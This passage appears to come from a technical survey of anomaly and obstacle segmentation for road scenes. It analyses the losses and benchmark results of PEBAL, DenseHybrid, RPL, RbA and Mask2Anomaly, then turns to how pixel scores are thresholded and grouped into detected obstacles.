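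The abstention loss also helps to raise the energy. At $E = -8$ and $r = 0.30$, its cross-entropy term contributes an upward gradient of 0.70. The hinge adds 0.40 with $\lambda = 0.1$, or 0.04 with the Lost and Found setting. The term containing the penalty adds only 0.004, even if training passes gradients through $a$. By this formula, the adaptive penalty can have little effect on pasted pixels, so it probably works mostly by discouraging abstention on the street.

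### Smoothness and sparsity

The third part of the loss applies to the energy map:

$$\ell_{reg} = \beta_1\,|E - E_{neighbour}| + \beta_2\,|E|$$

The neighbours are the horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels, and the weights are $\beta_1 = 5\times10^{-4}$ and $\beta_2 = 3\times10^{-6}$. The first term pushes adjacent pixels towards similar energies, because a real object covers a connected area. It also penalises the difference at the object's edge, where the energy should change abruptly. If a pasted pixel with energy −5 lies next to a road pixel with energy −14, the term is 0.0045.

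Tian and colleagues intend the second term to keep anomalies sparse, since most of a street image is normal. But when energies are negative, the term is larger at −14 than at −5, so minimising it slightly favours energies that look anomalous. This kind of sparsity term suits a score that is zero on normal pixels, and free energy is not zero there.

Both terms are tiny per pixel, yet Tian and colleagues write in the conference version that they chose the settings in the first epoch to bring the losses to a similar scale. That is consistent with the formulas only if the code sums some terms over the image and averages others.

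### Training the last block and computing the score

PEBAL starts from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and trains only its final classification block for another 20 epochs. The earlier layers keep the features they use to recognise roads, cars and people, which limits the damage to ordinary segmentation. But PEBAL can separate an anomaly from the street only if those features already differ between the two.

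On the Fishyscapes setting, mIoU fell by 0.19 points with WideResNet38, from 90.72 to 90.53, and by 0.75 with ResNet101, from 80.33 to 79.58. Training for the Lost and Found test lowered it by 0.81 points. The 0.19-point figure may be too favourable. Tian, Liu and colleagues explain in *Supplementary for Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation* that Nvidia held out different cities from those in the standard validation set when it trained this WideResNet38. The network had therefore probably seen the standard validation cities in training. When StarTwinkle evaluated the released PEBAL checkpoint, its mIoU was 89.57, about a point below the published value.

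PEBAL fine-tunes only the last block, which means training 1.3 million parameters and takes about 12 minutes per epoch. The entropy method of Chan and colleagues retrains the whole network, with 137.1 million parameters, and takes about 26 minutes per epoch. The time falls by only about half because every image still has to pass through the frozen layers. An epoch appears to contain the same number of images for both methods, but Chan and colleagues trained their main network for only four epochs. At these speeds, their method needs less than two hours in total, while PEBAL needs about four.

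At test time, the network makes one pass over the image. PEBAL labels each pixel with the known class that has the highest logit and computes its anomaly score as the free energy of the known-class logits, leaving out the extra class. It then smooths the energy map with a Gaussian filter, which averages each score with those around it. This suppresses isolated peaks but may also weaken the signal from an obstacle only a few pixels wide.

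PEBAL needs no second network, so it adds almost no computation to segmentation, but it is only as fast as the network it starts from. In StarTwinkle's run with WideResNet38, the evaluation loop took 2.7 seconds per Fishyscapes image. That time includes the evaluation code as well as the network, so it is an upper bound on the method's running time on that computer.

Tian and colleagues report that fine-tuning also slightly reduced the network's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.146 to 0.133.

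### What the joint loss adds

Tian and colleagues argue that the abstention and energy losses make up for each other's weaknesses. In their view, abstention learning separates normal from anomalous pixels precisely in the training examples but may overfit to them, while the energy loss generalises better but separates the pixels only weakly. They tested combinations of the losses on the Lost and Found test set, using WideResNet38 and AnomalyMix in every case.

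| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy baseline | 69.02 | 8.03 |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.73 | 3.81 |
| Energy loss and abstention with a fixed penalty | 73.21 | 2.97 |
| Energy loss and abstention with a per-pixel penalty | 77.19 | 1.19 |
| Same, with smoothness and sparsity | 78.29 | 0.81 |

Adding the energy loss to ordinary abstention learning raised AP by only half a point. Replacing the fixed penalty with the energy-based one added another 4 points and cut FPR95 by more than half. This is the best evidence for the joint design, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to adapt to each pixel. The gain could also come from the size of the penalties, since PEBAL's penalties on street pixels are far above the range recommended in *Deep Gamblers*. The ablation does not include a run with a large fixed penalty, such as 150, which would separate the two explanations.

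The 1.1-point gain in AP from smoothness and sparsity is less certain. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised AP by the same amount, from 77.15 to 78.29. With $m_{in}$ between −22 and −12 and $m_{out}$ between −8 and −2, AP ranged from 76.9 to 78.3 and FPR95 from 0.8 to 1.3. So PEBAL doesn't depend on a precise choice of margins, but changing these settings can shift AP by a point or more. Tian and colleagues report no repeated runs for the ablation.

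The FPR95 of 0.81 also depends on the test set. StarTwinkle notes that most of the Lost and Found test set is labelled as road, so it is a poor measure of false alarms on buildings or trees. On the Fishyscapes validation version, which has refined labels, PEBAL had an AP of 58.81 and an FPR95 of 4.76. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, its AP of 44.17 was only one point above SynBoost's, but its FPR95 of 7.58 was about half SynBoost's 15.79.

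Choi and colleagues later trained with the energy loss alone in a similar set-up, with the same type of network but a batch size of 8 instead of 16. They also tried a balanced energy loss. An untrained detector assigns most pasted pixels to a few known classes, such as road, and the balanced loss increases the margin and weight for pixels that resemble those classes.

| Training, WideResNet38 | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | FPR95, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | AP, Road Anomaly | FPR95, Road Anomaly |
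|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 31.34 | 10.16 | 23.26 | 65.12 |
| Energy loss | 45.61 | 8.21 | 32.59 | 53.01 |
| Balanced energy loss | 54.58 | 6.70 | 34.90 | 46.60 |
| PEBAL | 58.81 | 4.76 | 45.10 | 44.58 |
| PEBAL with balanced energy loss | 67.07 | 2.93 | 43.58 | 41.54 |

PEBAL scores about 13 points of AP higher than the plain energy loss on both datasets. The balanced loss, which uses no extra class, closes most of that gap on Lost and Found but not on Road Anomaly. Abstention therefore seems to add something that a better energy loss does not. The comparison gives weaker support to the claim that abstention is the more precise part, because abstention alone has a lower AP than the energy loss on both datasets.

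The PEBAL values in this comparison are identical to the published ones, so Choi and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining PEBAL. StarTwinkle retrained it with a batch size of 8 and, after 40 epochs, got an AP of 42.09 and an FPR95 of 16.73 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the released checkpoint reproduced the published AP of 58.81. The retrained model came closer on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, with an AP of 88.23 compared with 92.08.

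This result comes from one run reported on a personal blog, and several things could explain the difference. Batch size alone is an unlikely cause, since Choi and colleagues obtained strong results with the same size. In StarTwinkle's log, AP on Lost and Found peaks in the first half of the run and then varies from epoch to epoch. Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation results, while StarTwinkle reported the last one. The published validation score is therefore probably higher than a user should expect from a single run with no labelled anomalies for choosing a checkpoint.

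### Road Anomaly and the choice of backbone

Tian and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PEBAL is less effective on Road Anomaly, whose objects are more diverse and realistic than those in their other tests. With WideResNet38, PEBAL has an FPR95 of 44.58 on this dataset, which is far too high for a car. But its AP of 45.10 is more than twice the 19.54 of free energy without outlier training.

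The result depends heavily on the network. Tian and colleagues tested three networks, including a second WideResNet38 that Nvidia trained on the standard Cityscapes split without two of the company's refinements to the training labels.

| Network | Road Anomaly AP before PEBAL | Road Anomaly AP with PEBAL | Road Anomaly FPR95 with PEBAL | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP with PEBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
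| WideResNet38, main version | 19.54 | 45.10 | 44.58 | 58.81 |
| WideResNet38, standard split | 23.48 | 44.41 | 37.98 | 64.43 |
| ResNet101 | 24.44 | 62.37 | 28.29 | 59.83 |

ResNet101 is 17 points of AP ahead of the main WideResNet38 on Road Anomaly but only one point ahead on Lost and Found. Accuracy on ordinary streets doesn't explain the Road Anomaly gap, since the second WideResNet38 and ResNet101 have similar Cityscapes mIoU (81.8 and 80.3) but Road Anomaly results 18 points apart. These two networks also have almost equal scores before PEBAL training, so those scores would not have predicted which network would gain more.

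Both WideResNet38 networks were trained on Vistas before Cityscapes, which should have prepared them for more varied streets and makes their weaker results harder to explain. Since PEBAL leaves the earlier layers unchanged, the features of ResNet101 may separate the objects in Road Anomaly better. Road Anomaly also has only 60 images, so a few difficult scenes could account for part of the difference. With the balanced energy loss, AP fell from 45.10 to 43.58, although FPR95 improved by 3 points.

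## Hybrid, residual and mask-based detectors after PEBAL

Several detectors published between 2022 and 2024 still train on pasted objects but change other parts of PEBAL's design. DenseHybrid combines free energy with a second score. RPL leaves the segmentation network frozen, so anomaly training cannot damage ordinary segmentation. RbA and Mask2Anomaly classify regions instead of pixels. UNO combines uncertainty with an explicit outlier class. Many of these detectors use newer backbones, so their higher scores do not come only from better use of the pasted objects.

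### DenseHybrid: free energy plus an outlier probability

A network that learns to separate pasted objects from the street can fail on an object unlike any in its training set. A score that measures how well a pixel fits the normal data has a different weakness, because it can rate some anomalies as more normal than real street pixels. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, add the two kinds of score together:

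$$s = \ln P_{out} + E$$

$P_{out}$ is the outlier probability from a small additional output, and $E$ is the free energy of the known-class logits. Grcić and colleagues present $E$ as the negative logarithm of an unnormalised likelihood, $\hat p = \sum_c \exp(z_c)$. Turning $\hat p$ into a true likelihood would require dividing it by a constant that depends on all possible images. Nobody can compute that constant, but it is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect the ranking.

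Suppose a street pixel has an energy of −14 and an outlier probability of 0.01, which gives a score of −18.6. An object that resembles the training outliers might have an energy of −7 and a probability of 0.9, for a score of −7.1. If another object has the same energy but the additional output wrongly assigns it a probability of only 0.1, its score is −9.3, still far above that of the street.

The loss has one form for each kind of pixel:

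$$\ell = \begin{cases}-\ln p_y - \ln(1-P_{out}) & \text{on street pixels}\\ \beta\,(-\ln P_{out} - E) & \text{on pasted pixels}\end{cases}$$

On pasted pixels, training raises both the outlier probability and the free energy. PEBAL's hinge loss stops raising the energy once it reaches a margin. The energy term here has no such margin, so only the weight $\beta$, the street losses and the length of training limit how far the energy rises.

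No loss term directly lowers the energy of the street. Grcić and colleagues argue that ordinary classification already does so by raising the correct logit. This is only partly true. A gradient step on the logits lowers the energy when the correct class has more than half the probability, but the softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so classification does not keep that level fixed.

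For the Fishyscapes tests, Grcić and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a WideResNet38 network for ten epochs on Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from the ADE20K image collection. The table compares the combined score with its two parts on the validation sets.

| Score | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Lost and Found | AP, Static | FPR95, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier probability | 42.9 ± 4.2 | 42.1 ± 7.0 | 47.8 ± 5.0 | 41.6 ± 8.3 |
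| Free energy | 60.5 ± 2.6 | 7.4 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 0.7 |
| Both | 63.8 ± 2.9 | 6.1 ± 0.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |

The additional output learns directly to recognise pasted objects, but free energy provides most of the combined result, even on Static, where the test objects are also pasted.

The ablation has no run without pasted objects, but Tian and colleagues tested free energy without outlier training on the same Lost and Found images, with the same type of network, and got an AP of only 16.05. This suggests that the pasted objects help mainly by changing the known-class logits.

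DenseHybrid also detects distant obstacles well. On Lost and Found, its AP was 90.7 at 5 to 10 metres and 82.1 at 45 to 50 metres, whereas SynBoost's fell from 93.7 to 53.3. The extra output added 2.8 milliseconds to a 60.9-millisecond run time on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

Street pixels wrongly flagged as anomalies still reduce the quality of the label map. On StreetHazards, a simulated dataset, the network's mIoU on the known classes was 63.0. It fell to 45.8 when Grcić and colleagues relabelled as anomalous every pixel that scored above the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, and counted the resulting errors.

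The street images also matter for DenseHybrid. Its published AP on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track is 78.0, with a DenseNet-based network that Grcić and colleagues fine-tuned on Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists only 42.05 for a WideResNet38 version that didn't use Vistas or WildDash. The two versions differ in both network and street images, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for more of the 36-point gap.

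### RPL: a residual block beside a frozen network

RPL, short for residual pattern learning, trains a new block that runs beside part of an existing segmentation network. The block receives the backbone's features $f$, and its output is added to that of the network's own feature block:

$$\hat z = h\big(A(f) + R(f)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the existing feature block, $R$ the new block and $h$ the existing classification layers. The class labels still come from the original logits, $h(A(f))$, and cannot change because the whole original network stays frozen. The altered logits $\hat z$ are used only for the anomaly score, which is their free energy after Gaussian smoothing. On the Cityscapes test set, Liu and colleagues found that mIoU fell by 1.27 points with PEBAL and 0.95 with entropy maximisation, but not with RPL.

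On street pixels, the block learns to reproduce the frozen network's predicted class and its entropy. On pasted pixels, the loss is

$$0.05\,\max(0, -E)$$

The loss for a pasted pixel reaches zero only when its free energy is no longer negative. A pasted pixel with an energy of −8 has a loss of 0.4, and one at −5 still has a loss of 0.25, although it has passed PEBAL's margin of −6. The loss ignores street pixels. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning two margins and to stop the many street pixels from dominating the few pasted ones.

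They add a contrastive loss to make the detector less sensitive to unfamiliar surroundings. A small layer turns features into vectors called embeddings. For an embedding $r$ from a composite, another embedding $p$ of the same kind (normal or anomalous) and embeddings $n$ of the opposite kind, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(r\cdot p/\tau)}{\exp(r\cdot p/\tau)+\sum_n \exp(r\cdot n/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

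With a single opposite embedding $n$, the loss is 0.69 when $r$ is equally similar to $p$ and $n$, and 0.0025 when $r\cdot p$ is 0.8 and $r\cdot n$ is 0.2. The embeddings $p$ and $n$ can come from composites or from complete COCO photographs. Under the published definitions, the background of a COCO photograph counts as normal, so training draws the embeddings of a dog on a sofa towards those of a dog pasted on the road, and the embeddings of the living-room wall towards those of the street.

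Liu and colleagues tested the losses with WideResNet38. Every row in the table uses the residual block and pasted objects, and the values are AP on the validation images.

| Loss for the residual block | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 52.10 | 49.22 | 60.76 | 80.85 |
| Energy with two margins | 51.47 | 52.66 | 70.18 | 71.40 |
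| RPL's energy loss | 56.85 | 57.28 | 73.66 | 92.36 |
| With entropy matching | 63.72 | 63.02 | 76.43 | 93.25 |
| With contrastive loss as well | 70.61 | 71.61 | 88.55 | 96.91 |

The contrastive loss helps most on the anomaly track and Road Anomaly, where the surroundings differ most from Cityscapes. On Road Anomaly, it cut FPR95 from 30.66 to 17.74. The anomaly track has only ten validation images, so its 12-point gain is less certain. In another test, the block predicted logits on its own instead of adding its output to the frozen features. With the same energy loss, AP on Lost and Found dropped from 56.85 to 32.57, which suggests that RPL depends heavily on the features the frozen network has already learned.

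Because that network does not change, its free energy is a natural baseline for the effect of anomaly training. RPL's AP on Lost and Found and Road Anomaly is more than 50 points above the values Tian and colleagues measured for this baseline. That gain comes from the pasted objects, the whole COCO photographs and the new block's 30.9 million parameters together. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* reports an AP of 1.6 for RPL without fine-tuning. This is so far below plain free energy that the run may have used an untrained block, which would make it a poor baseline.

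The weight of 0.05 keeps false alarms low. At an energy threshold of zero, RPL wrongly flagged on average 1,949 out of about 1.8 million pixels per Cityscapes validation image, compared with 4,361 without the contrastive loss. Without that loss, raising the weight to 0.15 increased the count to 19,837. The block also helped other methods. When Liu and colleagues combined it with PEBAL, AP on the obstacle-track validation images rose from about 10 to 84.

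### Classifying regions instead of pixels

RbA and Mask2Anomaly both build on Mask2Former, a mask-based network with 100 learned vectors called queries. For each image, query $n$ produces a mask $M_n$, which gives every pixel a membership value between 0 and 1, and a probability $P_{n,k}$ for each class $k$. The network adds up the resulting votes at each pixel:

$$L_k = \sum_n P_{n,k}\,M_n$$

A pixel-based network classifies each position separately, so its score can jump from one pixel to the next. Masks reduce this speckle because all pixels in a mask share its class probabilities. A small stain on the asphalt can therefore stand out only if it changes the membership value. The training losses also compare whole masks with whole regions.

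During training, the network assigns each true region to one query, and most classes end up with a specialised query. *RbA* tests this by hiding every query except the one that specialises in a given class. Accuracy hardly changes for most classes, although it falls for rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses. The queries therefore behave much like separate yes-or-no classifiers, and a pixel that every one of them rejects is probably foreign. RbA uses the score

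$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$$

The next table shows why adding the votes also reduces errors at borders. It compares RbA with one minus the largest vote, using invented votes for road, person and car. For both scores, higher means more anomalous.

| Pixel | Votes | One minus largest vote | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | 0, 0, 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| Border of road and car | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
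| Ambiguous background | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.87 |
| Unknown object | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |

If the score uses only the largest vote, the border and the ambiguous background look much more anomalous than the car. RbA sums the votes for all classes, so several weak votes give both of them low scores. Only a pixel with almost no votes for any class scores high.

In fine-tuning, RbA keeps Mask2Former's usual losses and adds a squared hinge loss on pasted pixels:

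$$\ell_{RbA} = \max\Big(0,\ 5 + \sum_k \tanh(L_k)\Big)^2$$

The votes cannot be negative, so this hinge never reaches zero and keeps pushing them down throughout training. Replacing the 5 with −0.1 stops the push once the sum falls below 0.1. In repeated runs, this change lowered AP on Road Anomaly only from 85.24 to 84.01.

The fine-tuning lasts 2,000 iterations and changes only the decoder layers that produce the masks and their classes, which hold 0.21% of the network's parameters. Retraining the whole network on the same data instead raised AP on Lost and Found from 70.81 to 73.88 but lowered it on Road Anomaly from 85.42 to 76.00. The latter is below the 78.45 that RbA reached without outlier training, although FPR95 was still slightly better. Training on pasted objects can therefore harm detection on unfamiliar roads if it changes too much of the network.

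### When no region covers the anomaly

A mask-based detector can find an unknown object without predicting a mask for it. If the road mask leaves a hole around a crate and no other known-class mask fills it, the crate's pixels get low votes for every known class and therefore a high anomaly score. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that networks trained only for ordinary segmentation already assign certain masks to anomalies. The standard output discards these masks, but Maskomaly uses them to find anomalies without retraining the network.

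Detection fails when the mask of a known class covers the object. If the road mask extends across the crate with a vote of 0.95, the crate gets the same RbA score as the asphalt, −0.74. A pixel-based detector might still flag a few of the crate's pixels, but a smooth mask can cause the whole crate to be missed.

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, traced some missed anomalies to the way Mask2Former updates its queries. Each decoder layer updates a query using only features inside the mask that the previous layer predicted for it. This speeds up training, but the query receives no information about an anomaly outside that mask. Their detector, Mask2Anomaly, adds a second attention step for the pixels outside the mask. With a ResNet-50 backbone and no pasted objects, this change raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 10.60 to 32.35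 and cut FPR95 from 89.35 to 25.95.

Mask2Anomaly's score is one minus the largest vote:

$$s = 1 - \max_k L_k$$

Object borders can still get high anomaly scores without RbA's summing of votes. Rai and colleagues remove many of these false alarms with a filter that sets the score to zero on uncountable classes such as buildings, vegetation and sky, but keeps the score on the road. The filter also removes any anomaly that the network misclassifies as vegetation.

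The paper's description and formula differ on how to treat an object that no mask covers, such as a crate. According to the description, only regions with an unwanted class lose their score, so the crate would keep its score. But the formula keeps a pixel's score only if a mask confidently labels it as the road or a countable object, so the crate would lose its score.

Mask2Anomaly trains in two stages. The first teaches ordinary segmentation for 90,000 iterations with the backbone frozen. The second adds AnomalyMix composites for 4,000 iterations, with objects from 300 COCO photographs, and is meant to push the scores of pasted and street pixels apart. The printed loss does not quite do this. It uses $l_N = -\max_k L_k$, which is −1 on a confidently labelled street pixel, and penalises $\tfrac12 l_N^2$ there, so it is smallest when the network has no confidence in the street. Rai and colleagues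 probably intended to use $s$ instead:

$$\ell = \begin{cases}\tfrac12 s^2 & \text{on street pixels}\\ \tfrac12\max(0,\,0.75 - s)^2 & \text{on pasted pixels}\end{cases}$$

This version pushes street scores towards zero and pasted scores up to at least 0.75, which matches the stated aim.

Their ablations on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set separate the effect of the pasted objects from that of the filter. All four versions use ResNet-50 and the second attention step.

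| Filter | Pasted objects | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 32.35 | 25.95 |
| No | Yes | 68.95 | 24.07 |
| Yes | No | 35.05 | 87.11 |
| Yes | Yes | 69.41 | 9.46 |

Training on pasted objects roughly doubles AP with or without the filter, but hardly changes FPR95 unless the filter is also used. The filter alone made FPR95 much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the obstacles. If it removes more than 5% of the anomalous pixels, catching 95% of them requires a threshold so low that many street pixels are flagged too. Training on pasted objects may help by keeping masks of known classes from covering the obstacles.

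The full method lowered mIoU from 80.45 to 78.88 but improved the detection of whole obstacles. Its component F1 on the obstacle track was 69.8, compared with 4.8 for unmodified Mask2Former, so a mask-based network isn't automatically a good obstacle detector.

### Pasted objects and better backbones

*RbA* separates the two effects most clearly because it tests five backbones before and after training on pasted objects. WideResNet38 and ResNet101 are convolutional networks, and the other three are transformers. The values are AP.

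| Backbone | Road Anomaly, without | Road Anomaly, with | Lost and Found, without | Lost and Found, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 21.6 | 52.0 | 24.8 | 44.6 |
| ResNet101 | 38.1 | 61.9 | 30.1 | 47.1 |
| MViT | 57.2 | 73.1 | 47.8 | 63.7 |
| MixT | 65.7 | 78.1 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 70.8 |

Changing the backbone raises AP more than adding pasted objects does. Without pasted objects, replacing WideResNet38 with Swin-B raises AP by 57 points on Road Anomaly and 36 on Lost and Found. Pasted objects add 30 and 20 points, respectively, with WideResNet38, but only 7 and 10 with Swin-B.

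The gains may be smaller because a strong detector has less room to improve, rather than because pasted objects become less useful. Across backbones, pasted objects close a fairly steady share of the gap to a perfect AP, 32% to 39% on Road Anomaly and 18% to 30% on Lost and Found.

They also help find whole objects. With Swin-B, RbA's component F1 rose from 50.4 to 60.9 on the obstacle track and from 42.0 to 46.8 on the anomaly track.

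On the older backbones, RbA is not clearly better than PEBAL. With ResNet101, RbA has an AP of 61.9 on Road Anomaly and PEBAL has 62.4, while PEBAL leads by about 13 points on Lost and Found. With WideResNet38, RbA leads by 7 points on Road Anomaly and trails by 14 on Lost and Found. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks had different initial training and RbA's settings came from experiments with Swin-B. Still, the results give little support to the idea that region classification alone accounts for the higher scores.

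Another experiment in *RbA* applies older methods to the same Mask2Former network with Swin-B:

| Method | Pasted objects | Road Anomaly AP | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | No | 77.31 | 58.52 | 22.14 | 82.25 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 79.01 | 62.67 | 25.60 | 75.32 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.57 | 36.94 | 21.12 | 80.27 |
| RbA | Yes | 85.42 | 70.81 | 6.30 | 82.20 |

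Without anomaly training, the largest logit gives an AP of 77.31 on Road Anomaly, far above the 45.10 of the original PEBAL with WideResNet38. PEBAL's training raises this AP by less than 2 points and lowers mIoU by 7 points, although it also cuts FPR95 on Road Anomaly from 16.90 to 7.21. DenseHybrid's training lowers AP on Lost and Found by more than 21 points. The two older losses were designed for pixel-based logits, and all the tests come from the RbA paper, so better settings might improve these results. RbA shows that pasted objects can help this network without much damage to its ordinary segmentation.

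Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 79.70 on Road Anomaly with a frozen ResNet-50, so a large backbone is not essential. Without pasted objects, unmodified Mask2Former with the larger Swin-S backbone, which is still smaller than Swin-B, had an AP of 30.96 on Lost and Found. With ResNet-50, adding only the second attention step gave 32.35, and pasted objects then raised this to 68.95. How much pasted objects help therefore depends on the decoder and the score as well as the backbone.

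### UNO and later designs

UNO, which Delić and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings back the explicit outlier class of earlier detectors and combines it with uncertainty about the known classes. An object can score high because it resembles the training outliers or because no known class fits it. The *ClimaOoD* experiments changed UNO's training images without removing the outliers, so they don't measure how much the outliers help UNO.

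More recent work uses models trained on both images and text. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) keeps Mask2Anomaly's mask-based architecture and applies MaskCLIP to it. MaskCLIP adapts CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to label image regions. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses CLIP. CLIP's training data covers far more kinds of object than the 80 in COCO, which could help with objects unlike the pasted ones. It also makes the contribution of pasted objects harder to measure, because that data may already include many of the kinds of object used in testing.

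## From anomaly scores to detected obstacles

A vehicle's planner needs a list of objects and their positions, but detectors such as PEBAL and RbA output a score for every pixel. Turning the scores into a list takes a threshold, a rule for grouping the flagged pixels and a way to remove false regions. Each step can introduce errors, so even if a detector ranks pixels well, the final list may combine two sheep into one obstacle or include a shadow. Another option is to train an object detector, which outputs boxes directly.

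### Setting a threshold without real anomalies

Developers who have no images of real anomalies can still measure false alarms on ordinary street images. For example, they can choose the threshold that flags 0.1% of normal pixels, which is about 2,100 pixels in a 2,048 by 1,024 Cityscapes image. Those pixels could form one false obstacle 46 pixels wide and high, or hundreds of specks, so limiting the number of false pixels does not limit the number of false objects.

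In their entropy experiments, Chan and colleagues considered only thresholds of 0.3 or more, because lower ones damaged ordinary segmentation too much. This limit doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will miss, which varies between datasets. On the pasted objects of Fishyscapes, about three quarters of the anomalous pixels had an entropy above 0.71 after training. On the real objects of Lost and Found, the median was only 0.59. A threshold of 0.7 would flag about three quarters of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes but fewer than half in Lost and Found.

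The scores of normal pixels also change between datasets. De Jorge and colleagues found that these scores rose at night and in bad weather, so a threshold chosen on clear days would cause more false alarms in those conditions.

Benchmarks can use their labels to choose the threshold for turning anomaly scores into detected obstacles. By default, the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* evaluation of Chan and colleagues uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1. A detector in a car has no such labels, so it may perform worse there than on the benchmark.

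### Grouping pixels and removing false regions

The simplest grouping rule joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions called connected components. Very small regions are often noise, and the default *SegmentMeIfYouCan* processing discards those below 500 or 50 pixels, depending on the track. A size limit also removes distant obstacles. With the example camera used earlier for the scale map, a square crate 30 centimetres wide covers 50 pixels at 85 metres and 500 pixels at 27 metres. With a minimum of 500 pixels, the crate would appear in the list only about two seconds before a car travelling at 50 km/h reached it.

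Other filters use knowledge of the scene. Mask2Anomaly, for example, ignores anomalies on buildings, vegetation and sky. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) uses depth to remove false boxes caused by road markings and shadows, because such boxes could trigger emergency braking. On a flat road, depth changes steadily from one image row to the next, but on an upright object it hardly changes. The filter keeps a box if enough of its pixels show little change. Far from the car, the change is too small to measure, so the filter keeps all distant boxes.

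On average, the filter reduced the false positive rate by 18.4% and raised recall by 4.1%. A filter that only removes boxes cannot find new objects, but it can raise recall if the evaluation counts a fixed number of boxes per image, because removing false boxes makes room for true ones. The filter may also discard a plank or metal sheet lying flat, because the object's depth changes in almost the same way as the road's.

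### Meta classification

Chan and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to decide which regions to keep. They call this meta classification because the model judges the output of another classifier. For each connected component, they compute 83 features from the segmentation network's softmax output. These include the mean and variance of the entropy, the region's size and position, the ratio of its area to its boundary, and the known classes around it. Logistic regression combines the features $x_i$ into the probability that the region touches a real anomaly:

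$$P = \sigma\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{83} w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the $w_i$ are learned weights. Because the model is linear, developers can see how much each feature contributes. After outlier training, entropy had the greatest influence.

A region counts as a hit if it overlaps a labelled anomaly by even one pixel. Chan and colleagues chose this rule because they treat every anomalous pixel as a possible hazard. A region that touches no anomaly is a false detection, however small. The table gives the errors on the 1,203 Lost and Found test images. Its first and last rows are the two settings Chan and colleagues compare, and the middle rows show the threshold with the fewest errors among those of 0.3 or more.

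| Method | Threshold | False regions | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no outlier training | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| With meta classifier | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Entropy after outlier training | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| With outlier training and meta classifier | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The full method makes 52% fewer errors than the best baseline. Most of this reduction comes from the meta classifier, which cuts errors by 43% without outlier training. Outlier training alone cuts them by 24%, and adding it to the meta classifier removes another 116 errors.

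The meta classifier helps because it makes a low threshold usable. At a threshold of 0.3, the outlier-trained network misses only 191 objects but produces 8,068 false regions, almost seven per image. The classifier reduces the false regions to 290, but another 117 objects are missed. A total that weights both kinds of error equally doesn't show this increase in missed objects, which may be more dangerous than false alarms.

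The baseline's reported F1 of 0.69 doesn't match its error counts. The other rows of the published results imply a test set of about 1,660 objects, which gives the baseline an F1 of about 0.48. The full method's F1 is 0.82, so the improvement is probably larger than reported.

The meta classifier may perform worse on new roads than in its published test. Chan and colleagues trained and tested it on regions from the Lost and Found test set, leaving out one region at a time. According to the dataset comparison in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, that test set has only 13 scenes and 9 types of object, and many frames come from the same videos. The classifier may therefore have been tested on a crate in one frame after training on the same crate in the next. Unlike the threshold rule, it also needs labelled anomalies. Composites could supply these, but the published test used only regions from real images.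 False detections outside the road did not count in that test.

### Separating neighbouring objects

Connected components merge objects that touch in the image, so a flock of sheep can become one region. The sIoU metric does not penalise this, but a planner may need to distinguish a sheep walking into the lane from the others staying on the verge.

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore labelled each anomalous object separately in three existing test sets. The first is RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, where 262 regions in 100 images became 739 objects. The second is RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track, where the count rose from 388 to 557. Some of that increase probably comes from added images, since the set grew from 327 images to 412. The difference matches the number of night and extreme-weather images left out of the original experiments, which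 was 85. The third is the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set, which has 275 images.

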